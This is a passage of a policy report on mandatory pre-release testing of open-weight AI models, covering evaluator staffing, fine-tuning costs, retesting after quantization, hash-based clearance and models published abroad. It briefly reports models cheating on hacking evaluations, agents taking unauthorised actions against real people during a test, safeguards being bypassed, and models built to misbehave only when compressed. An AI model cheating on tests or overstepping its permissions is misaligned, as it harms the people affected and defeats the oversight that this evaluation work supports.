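The number of teams needed equals the number of releases a year, multiplied by the length of a test in years, divided by the share of the year each team can spend testing. If teams test for 70% of the year and spend the rest on leave, training and building new tests, then 24 releases a year with six-week tests require 24 × 6/52 ÷ 0.7, or about four teams. The table rounds up to whole teams.

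| Models a year | Two-week test | Six-week test | Twelve-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 6 | 17 | 33 |

A team with five machine-learning engineers and two specialists each in chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks would have 13 members. Four teams would need 52 people, about half the size of UK AISI's technical staff. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so four teams would cost about $18 million a year.

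The think tank's plan for a fully equipped CAISI costs $84 million a year, including $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. The plan is based on the centre's existing tasks, so a legal duty to fine-tune two dozen models would need more testing money than even this much larger budget provides.

### What happens when ten models arrive in three weeks?

Raschka's dates show how a cluster of releases would lengthen waiting times. Suppose four teams were free on January 27 and developers submitted each of those ten models for a six-week test on its actual release date. The first four tests would start immediately, but the other six developers would have to wait for a team to finish.

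| Arrangement | Average wait for a test to start | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four teams, all ten models | 24 days | 64 days |
| Four teams, the two smallest models exempt | 14 days | 29 days |
| Six teams, all ten models | 10 days | 28 days |
| Ten teams, all ten models | None | None |

Exempting the two smallest models, Nanbeige 4.1 3B and Cohere's Tiny Aya, would cut the longest wait in the queue by more than half, about as much as hiring two extra evaluation teams.

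Ten teams would remove the queue, but with 24 releases a year they would spend only 28% of their time on these tests. They could use the quiet months to retrain open-weight models already in circulation, which evaluators need as a baseline for marginal risk. A regulator could also borrow staff from laboratories during busy periods, or test the most capable models first instead of in order of arrival. Testing by capability would cost little, but a developer with a mediocre model might be repeatedly moved back in the queue.

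### What would it cost to fine-tune a very large model?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). A common way of retraining all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer must store the weights, the planned changes to them and a record of earlier changes. K3 would therefore need about 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting 600 chips for two weeks at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $600,000. For GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, the same calculation gives about $150,000.

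An evaluator can save money by training a small add-on, called an adapter, instead of retraining the original weights. K3 might then fit on about 70 chips, which would cost roughly $70,000 for two weeks. Adapters can be effective. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes one that gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model very strong results on coding tests. But an attacker with more money could retrain all the weights, so a test that used only adapters might underestimate the danger.

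The Institute for Security and Technology argues that CAISI's main constraint is the cost of expert staff, because running a finished model is fairly cheap. Fine-tuning narrows the gap between the two costs. If all 24 models were as large as K3, renting the chips would cost about $15 million a year, compared with $18 million for staff. The tests may also need more computing than evaluators have allowed. UK AISI found that modest limits on computing make models look less capable of hacking than they are. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

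### Who should pay?

Staff and fine-tuning would cost up to about $33 million a year, or $1.4 million per model. This estimate leaves out secure buildings, the design of new tests and the computing used to run them.

Taxpayers could afford to fund the evaluations. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for all of CAISI's work in 2027, and the Institute for Security and Technology says the draft Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year. Public funding would spare small developers the cost, but Congress sets it annually, and a budget cut could leave CAISI with a legal duty to test models and too few staff to do it.

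If developers paid a fee for each model evaluated, funding would rise with the workload. A fee of $1.4 million would hardly matter to Google or Meta, but it would equal about 3% of Z.ai's 2024 revenue. FRONTIER's July text would charge large developers a fee only to cover the cost of running the register they must join. Very large developers would also have to pay their IVOs a negotiated price.

The third possibility is a levy that all large developers pay, whether or not they submit a model that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes industry fees to support accredited auditors. It also proposes that a neutral body assign the work, which would make auditors less dependent on the companies they test. The proposed fees are opt-in, so a mandate would have to make them compulsory.

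Raising $33 million from Meta and Alphabet alone would take less than $70 of every $1 million of their 2024 revenue. Companies that publish few or no weights would object to paying for tests of their rivals' free products. But a levy proportional to revenue is probably the best source of money, because a developer's income is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is or how much work it will take to test.

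A university or a non-profit such as the Allen Institute for AI has little revenue to tax, and the fee could cost more than some of its projects. The Institute for Security and Technology compares mandatory evaluation to a "tollbooth" for start-ups approaching the frontier. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses a similar problem by waiving the fee for a small company's first drug application, though it still reviews the drug. An AI regulator could do the same for small developers. It would need to check who paid for the training, because a large company could otherwise avoid the fee by publishing through a small partner.

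### Ways to reduce the work

A quick screening test would save the most time. Suppose the law covered 100 models a year, and each got a two-day screening test with its refusals removed. If 24 went on to a six-week test, the scheme would need about five teams instead of 17.

A short test can miss an ability that appears only occasionally. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program in 4% of trials, while its predecessor never did. At that rate, a screening test of 20 trials would produce no successes 44% of the time, and a test of 100 trials about 2% of the time. Even if evaluators screen out only models that do badly on much easier tasks, a regulator should give a random sample of those models the full test to find out how often the screening is wrong.

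Automated tests can also save staff time, especially if evaluators share them. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre. Laboratories that share a benchmark don't each have to write their own, though a developer could train a model against it once the questions become known.

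Automation can't replace people entirely. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so an automatic score may not reflect what a model can do. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators sometimes have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out why it succeeded or failed.

Tests that run with little supervision can also cause harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine hacking test in July in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. An evaluator that has deliberately made a model more dangerous has even more reason to isolate it and have someone supervise the test.

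Evaluators could shorten the delay by starting before training ends, though this would not reduce their work. If an evaluator did four weeks of preparation and testing on earlier checkpoints, the developer might wait only two weeks after finishing the model. But late training can add abilities that the earlier checkpoints lacked, so the evaluator would still have to fine-tune and test the final one. Each checkpoint is also another set of weights to protect. Evaluators can also test a model before its weights are released if the developer first offers it through its own service. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, but evaluators could not retrain it during that time without Moonshot's help.

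### What should happen when time runs out?

Developers need evaluations to have a deadline, because an overworked evaluator could otherwise keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI did not finish in time, whatever the reason. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this would weaken the evaluation requirement most when CAISI had the most work.

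In the January and February example, when a 60-day deadline passed, evaluators would still be testing four of the ten models and would not have started on another two. A developer that expected a bad result might deliberately submit its model during a busy month. A result that came after the weights were released could only warn people.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. For open weights, a rule could allow 60 days and one extension of 30, which the evaluator would have to justify in writing. In the example, two models' evaluations would still not be finished in time. The rule should therefore also require evaluators to screen every model in its first two weeks and give priority to any that look dangerous. A developer could then publish when the deadline passed only if its model had scored low enough on dangerous capabilities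 in the screening. For the others, the government would have to persuade a court to extend the wait.

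## When must a changed model be tested again?

After an evaluator tests a model, the developer might train it further, compress it or package it with new tools before publishing it. If every change required another six-week test, developers would avoid fixing small faults. But without any retesting, a developer could submit a weak version and publish a strong one.

Clearance should probably cover only the exact files the evaluator tested. A quick comparison would be enough to extend it to small changes, but larger changes would need a full test.

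### When testers had an earlier version

Developers often give outside testers an unfinished model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with AI help from companies' and evaluators' reports, lists several cases. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another two days later, ahead of a February 5 launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

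A later version of a model is sometimes more capable than the one evaluators tested. The outside group that tested GPT-4 for power-seeking before its 2023 launch did not have access to the final model. OpenAI acknowledged that the final model had improved in ways relevant to the earlier one's limitations, such as by handling longer texts.

The tested and released versions of a model can also differ in their safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the version of o1 they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. OpenAI kept training o1 after testing a near-final checkpoint. According to OpenAI's *Scope of testing*, the later changes were "incremental" improvements in formatting and following instructions, so the company decided that its earlier results still applied. That may well have been right, but OpenAI was judging its own model.

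Outsiders usually can't check which version of a closed model a company tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that only Anthropic identified the evaluated version, and only partly. Anthropic stated that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but the public could not confirm that the model on Anthropic's servers was the same one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records whether a company's final safety tests used the released version.

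### Which changes matter most

| Change before publication | Likely effect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Further training to improve abilities | Large gains are possible | Full test |
| A smaller model trained on the first one's answers | Many of the first model's abilities in a cheaper model | Full test, as a new model |
| Added tools | Large gains on some tasks | Tests of those tasks |
| New safety training | More refusals, with the underlying knowledge often intact | Fine-tuning test, if the developer relies on the new safeguards |
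| Compression | Unpredictable changes in refusals, and possible return of erased knowledge | Comparison with the original |
| Repackaging the same numbers | None | Check that the numbers match |

A small amount of further training can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason through problems. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 US mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for V3. By DeepSeek's figures, the extra training took about 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3. Mathematics is not a dangerous ability, but the example shows how much more capable a published model could be than the checkpoint that evaluators cleared.

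Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, can pass on much of the larger model's ability. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its R1 model. The Qwen model then scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Clearance for a large model should not cover a smaller one distilled from it, since far more people can run the smaller model.

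Even harmless training can weaken safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to about 16%. New safety training is meant to strengthen safeguards, but it often hides an ability without removing it, as the fine-tuning experiments on unlearning showed. A developer whose model has failed an evaluation should therefore have to show that a new safeguard survives fine-tuning.

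### What compression does to a model

Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. A common version replaces 16-bit numbers with 4-bit ones, which can take only 16 values. Developers often publish compressed copies themselves, and OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format.

A compressed copy of a model can seem as good as the original while refusing far less often. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six small models. In nine versions, text quality stayed the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) also found that the model that best kept its accuracy on one medical exam lost the most refusals on a safety test.

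The number of bits used to store each weight is a poor guide to how compression affects a model's safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) reported that every compression method it tested weakened safety, and that using fewer bits weakened it more. But Kaya found changes in both directions in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). When the start of a compliant reply was already written for it, a 4-bit Qwen model gave harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original. A 4-bit Llama model complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Another 4-bit format had no significant effect on either model.

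Kaya also added random errors of the same size to the weights. On average, these barely changed the models' behaviour, so the effect depended on which way the rounding moved each weight. The study covered only three small models, but it is a good reason not to exempt every 4-bit copy, or every copy made by a particular method, from retesting.

For open weights, a change in refusals matters less than a change in ability, because hostile users can remove the refusals anyway. The more serious concern is that compression can bring back knowledge the developer tried to erase. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites research in which compressed models recovered up to 83% of the erased knowledge. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5 and compression cancels the change.

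A developer could deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once compressed, as researchers have already done. An evaluator who tested only the full-precision version could clear a model whose published 4-bit copy was dangerous.

### How a hash ties clearance to one file

A regulator can use hashes to make sure that the developer publishes what the evaluator tested:

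1. The developer puts everything it plans to publish in one folder, including the weights, settings and the template that formats conversations.
2. A program calculates a hash of each file, usually with a standard method called SHA-256, and lists the results in a manifest.
3. The evaluator recalculates the hashes from the files it received and tests that copy.
4. The clearance quotes a hash of the manifest, which identifies the whole set.
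5. On release day, the regulator downloads the published files, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

If the hashes don't match, the clearance doesn't apply. Users can make the same check, and Hugging Face already displays SHA-256 hashes for large files.

A hash can't show whether a change matters. Splitting the same weights into 50 files instead of 40 produces new hashes, although the model is identical. The evaluator can confirm this by checking that every weight matches. A 4-bit copy is harder to assess because almost all the weights have changed, even if the model behaves the same way.

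A hash of the weights also doesn't cover how people run the model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the temporary memory in which a model keeps track of a conversation. Compressing it to 4 bits eliminated 90% of one Qwen model's refusals, though the weights hadn't changed. The model had already lost most of its ability to follow ordinary instructions under milder compression, at 6 bits, so the result may be evidence of a broken model more than a dangerous one. Still, if a developer recommends such a setting, the evaluator should test the model with it.

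### Proving that a compressed copy is equivalent

An ordinary comparison checks whether two models differ, but it may find no significant difference simply because it used too few tasks. In an equivalence test, the changed copy passes only if the evaluator can rule out a difference larger than a set margin.

Kaya used a margin of five percentage points in either direction. The study gave both versions the same prompts and also tested 8-bit copies, which should behave almost exactly like the originals. Their verdicts differed from the originals' on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, but the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points. Evaluators should compare overall scores rather than individual answers, since a few changed answers are normal.

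Under a release rule, the evaluator mainly needs to show that the changed copy is not more dangerous than the original. Suppose the two versions are equally capable but get different results on 10% of tasks. To have a 90% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the copy is less than five percentage points better, the evaluator needs about 0.10 × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.05² tasks, or 340. If results differ on 20% of tasks, the evaluator needs about 690.

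Retesting a changed model should take much less time than a full evaluation, because the evaluator already has the tasks and the original model's scores. The evaluator should run the tasks with refusals removed from both versions. If the original was cleared because certain knowledge had been erased from it, the evaluator should also repeat the fine-tuning test on the changed model.

### What FRONTIER counts as a substantial modification

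FRONTIER's July text requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model that is new or has a "substantial modification". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines such a modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples are releasing weights, adding a feature and enabling a new way to fine-tune the model.

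All three examples concern how people get or use the model. The definition doesn't mention changes to the weights, so a developer could argue that further training falls outside it. Officials could answer that the retrained model is "new", but the bill doesn't define that word. The bill's rule for counting a model's training computation refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that the drafters meant the definition to cover further training.

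The definition is also circular, because a change is substantial only if it requires an assessment. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria. A good starting point is the bill's list of altered models that an emergency order covers. The list includes fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, as well as models developed after the order and trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, such as distilled ones.

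The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments and the IVO's seven-day supplemental reports wouldn't reliably catch a late change, because the developer doesn't have to announce a release in advance or tell its IVO about each new checkpoint. Suppose a developer switches checkpoints on day 0 and the IVO finds out on day 10. If the IVO concludes on day 20 that its earlier findings no longer hold, its supplemental report is due on day 27.

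### Should clearance lapse when a closed model becomes open?

A model cleared as a closed service should be tested again before its weights are published, because the evaluator may have relied on protections that downloaded copies lack. FRONTIER's definition covers this change but requires only a new report, which could list the old tests and say that no outsider had run new ones.

A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, treats open-weights release and a hosted service as separate "distribution modes". A mandate could make the same distinction and require each clearance to state which modes it covers.

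If the weights haven't changed since the service was evaluated, the evaluator's measurements of the model's abilities remain valid, and it would need to add only tests of what users could do with the weights. It could also run those tests before the service launched and approve the service and the release of the weights together. That would suit developers like Moonshot, which published Kimi K3's weights soon after launching the service.

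### Which trigger is hardest to evade?

| Trigger for a full repeat test | Could a developer clear a weak version and publish a strong one? | Needless repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the files | No | Very high, because even repackaging counts |
| Added computing above a set share | Yes, if the extra training is cheap | Some, because long training on a harmless subject counts |
| Higher measured capability | Only if the tests miss the improvement | Low |
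| Listed types of change | Yes, with a method not on the list | Some, because minor examples of a listed change count |

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. A mandate that used the same threshold for repeat tests would miss a change like the one from DeepSeek's V3 to R1, which needed only about a twentieth of the computing used to train V3.

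A capability trigger is less reliable when the developer tests the changed model itself, because it has a reason to understate the change. A list of changes that require retesting is easy to apply but can go out of date quickly.

The triggers work better together. Any new hash would suspend the clearance, and the type of change would determine whether the evaluator checks the numbers, runs an equivalence test or starts a full evaluation. A score outside the margin would also lead to a full evaluation. The evaluator should always compare the new version with the last fully tested one, so that a series of small gains can't add up unnoticed.

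The clearance should cover everything the developer releases for use with the model, including add-ons. Otherwise, a developer could publish the cleared weights unchanged, along with a small adapter that restores a dangerous ability, and the hash of the main files would still match.

### Approving changes in advance

The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies to update their risk reports when a model changes materially, for example through further training or access to more tools. If a company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months even without such a change. Assessing a changed model before release is the right order for open weights, but the company itself judges whether a change is material.

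The US Food and Drug Administration can avoid repeated reviews of medical software that manufacturers keep improving. Under a power Congress granted in 2022, it can approve a change-control plan along with the original device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

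An open-weight developer could submit a similar plan with its first checkpoint. The plan might list two weeks of training to reduce false statements and a 4-bit copy made by a named method. For each change, it would set the test and the largest acceptable increase in dangerous abilities. If the result stayed within the limit, the evaluator would add the changed model's hash to the clearance.

The FDA lets manufacturers run the agreed tests themselves, and it can seek a recall if an update proves unsafe. For open-weight models, the evaluator should run the tests and finish them before publication. If a change goes over the limit, the developer could still publish the version the evaluator already cleared, or submit the new one for a full test.

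## What can the duty do about models published abroad?

The strongest open-weight models come from China, and a testing duty mainly binds developers that a country's courts can reach. If Congress imposed such a duty, Moonshot could still publish its next model from Beijing, and Americans could download it the same day.

Governments can make an untested foreign model harder to sell, host and buy, though this affects businesses much more than criminals. They can also test it quickly themselves. A domestic duty is still useful, because American companies hold closed models stronger than anything yet published and could release the weights of one at any time.

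### How far apart are closed, Chinese and American models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a general index of ability from the company Artificial Analysis. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. That puts the American leader about three months behind the Chinese one. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

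These gaps grow by a day each day until a better open model is released. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Most estimates for hacking are larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of cybersecurity tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, as a closed model released four months before it. In simulated attacks on company networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because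 it rests on fewer tests.

| Estimate | What it measured | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 months |

UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its later tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has since held roughly steady while published models have become more capable. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June.

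The estimated lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models for questions they can see. None of these estimates measures how much models can help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

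### Would testing push users to untested foreign models?

Critics of a domestic duty argue that it would delay American models but not Chinese ones, and that businesses that want weights would then choose a model nobody had tested for them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if the United States abandoned open weights, more dangerous Chinese models could spread worldwide. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese models are already the default for developers who want to run their own, mainly because of their price. The price difference can be large. By AISI's figures, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three.

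Hedlin's warning is about banning open-weight models or giving up on them, and a test lasting a few weeks is a much smaller burden. By Raschka's measure, American open-weight models are about 12 weeks behind Chinese ones. A six-week wait would widen that gap to about 18 weeks, but starting the test on earlier checkpoints might cut the wait to two weeks. Some users would switch during that time. Others choose a model for its price, its licence or the country it comes from, which a short delay would not change.

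If evaluators used a marginal-risk standard, the duty would also seldom bar an American model that trails a published Chinese one. It would matter most when an American release was the first to cross a dangerous threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish some weights, and any of them could immediately put American open weights ahead by publishing a leading closed model. A model that trails on a general index could also lead in one subject, such as biology. Chinese competition is therefore a poor reason to exempt American open-weight models from testing, as the White House's August framework reportedly does.

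Supporters of a duty also expect foreign developers to accept testing in return for access to large markets. This is plausible for companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which sell access to hosted versions of their models. A government could allow those sales only if the companies submitted their weights for testing before publishing them. Banning free downloads alone would put less pressure on the companies, because these bring in no direct revenue.

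Some developers have left a market instead. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan-Large model excludes the European Union, and Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights from people and companies based there. The files for both models remained easy to download.

### Where could a country apply the duty?

| Point of control | What it could stop | What would continue once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a model on the market | Official releases and sales by companies that do business there | Downloads from abroad and private use |
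| Hosting sites | Easy downloads from well-known sites | File sharing and downloads from foreign sites |
| Cloud providers | Ready-made services that run the model | Use on private machines and on rented chips |
| Government purchasing | Use by agencies and their suppliers | All other use |
| Testing after publication | Nothing directly | All use, but with a warning to defenders |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there if its open-weight model carries systemic risk. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it would struggle to collect from a company with no European assets. In August 2025, the Commission published the first list of companies that had signed the Code of Practice, and no Chinese developer was on it.

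The Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover models whose developers exclude Europe. A European company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the developer's duties. Few start-ups could afford to evaluate a model with trillions of parameters, so most would pick a different one. The prospect of losing those customers gives the foreign developer some reason to have the model tested. The rule would not affect someone using the model privately for crime.

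Market rules work better on services than on downloadable model weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model.

Hosting sites are an easier target, because a few of them handle most downloads and Hugging Face is an American company. A law could require such sites to wait for a test result before offering a large new model. This would slow the model's spread in its first days, when few people have copies. But a developer could post the files on a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and anyone could copy them from there. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on abusive forum posts,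 but copies kept circulating elsewhere.

Cloud providers have more control over the biggest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes and need the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most users will therefore rent access from a company that runs the model for them, and the law could require that company to offer only tested models or to screen requests for misuse. A customer who rents only the chips and loads a private copy is harder to detect, because the provider may not know what is running.

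This control weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises 2025 research which found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year. A model with a dangerous ability that needs a data centre today may soon have an equivalent that runs on a home computer, where cloud providers can't block it.

Export controls regulate what leaves a country, so they don't help much with Chinese models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

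Governments can also refuse to buy untested models. A purchasing rule would reach agencies and their suppliers quickly, without a dispute over who may publish what. Hedlin proposes that the US government give preference to secure American open-weight models and promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories that deliver models meeting set standards for performance and safety. Those standards could include an outside fine-tuning test. Neither purchasing rules nor these payments would restrain a foreign developer that sells nothing to the US government.

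### Testing foreign models before and after publication

CAISI has tested several Chinese models after their release, and rival companies can do the same. Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, a government laboratory's results would be a better basis for official action.

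Defenders can still learn what to fix from tests run after a model is published. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Testing new closed models gives an early idea of what open ones may do a few months later.

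Foreign developers sometimes leave a short period for testing before they release a model's weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* said the model was available as a hosted service and promised the weights by November 4, 12 days after the October 23 launch. That gave evaluators another chance to query a model before its weights were released, as UK AISI and CAISI had done with Kimi K3. AISI published its detailed network tests of K3.1 Pro about five weeks after the weights came out.

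According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot says it measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Nobody outside the company could check its figures at launch. AISI's results show that the model still had a strong hacking ability. This doesn't directly contradict Moonshot's account, because attacking a network takes skills besides writing exploits.

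### What China requires of its own developers

China already tests AI models before companies offer them to the Chinese public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can test the model themselves before registration.

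The tests mainly concern what a chatbot says. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, on matters such as threats to state power and discrimination. The model must refuse at least 95% of these and no more than 5% of a second set of acceptable questions. These tests measure refusals in the version the company supplies, but users of open weights can remove those refusals. The 2023 rules also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in China, so it is unclear whether they apply to publishing weights for download.

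China's draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, proposed on October 16, 2026, could bring Beijing closer to approving the weights themselves. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

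A developer would probably need a licence to publish a restricted model's weights for the first time, because the exemption would apply only afterwards. Chinese officials could then require a test for dangerous abilities, but the reported terms don't oblige them to, and they could equally use the power to keep valuable technology from rivals. If they held back the strongest models, fewer untested ones would reach users elsewhere, and the case against a duty in other countries would weaken.

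### Could one country accept another's test?

Governments have more experience testing models together than relying on each other's verdicts. A network of AI institutes, whose members include the US, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore but not China, ran its first joint exercise in 2024 on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The exercise showed that small differences in method can change a model's score. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 went further by producing a shared public finding.

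Mutual recognition would mean that a model cleared in one country did not need a second test in another. No such arrangement exists for AI models, and few governments have a clearance process that others could recognise. These arrangements can be slow to develop. The US and the EU agreed in 2017 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but American officials did not finish assessing the inspectorates of every EU country until 2019.

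Mutual recognition of evaluations would suit open weights in one respect, because a hash can prove that two countries are discussing the same files. The countries would still need to agree on what kind of attacker evaluators should imitate, how much they can spend on fine-tuning and what counts as failing. Each would probably keep its classified weapons tests secret and share only the result. Britain and the US could start with the unclassified tests their institutes already run together.

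An agreement with China would be harder, though Hedlin thinks American open-weight models would improve the chances of one. If both countries published leading models, an agreement would place similar limits on each. If only China did, an American proposal for strict testing might look like an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. The same reasoning favours a domestic duty, because the United States could hardly ask China to accept tests that it doesn't require of its own developers.

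### A trade instead of a duty

The Manhattan Institute would encourage American companies to publish more open-weight models instead of requiring them to test the few they publish now. The leading companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and imitation of their models. Under the institute's proposal, any company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular.

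This approach answers the displacement objection more directly than a duty does, because it gives users a tested alternative to Chinese models. It would not cover any company that didn't want the protection, including a start-up that published a dangerous model. A schedule could also pressure evaluators to clear a model by the promised date, so the agreement would have to let a company keep its protection if it missed the date after an adverse finding.

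Raschka's figures suggest that an American company that published a closed model six months after launching it would offer roughly what Ergo does now, and that it would have to publish one about three months old to match Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing newer models would help the scheme compete with Chinese models, but it would also bring releases closer to the frontier, where an evaluator has fewer published models to compare them with and a mistaken clearance would add the most risk. Congress could combine the trade with a duty requiring companies outside the scheme to pass a test as well before publishing a model near the frontier.
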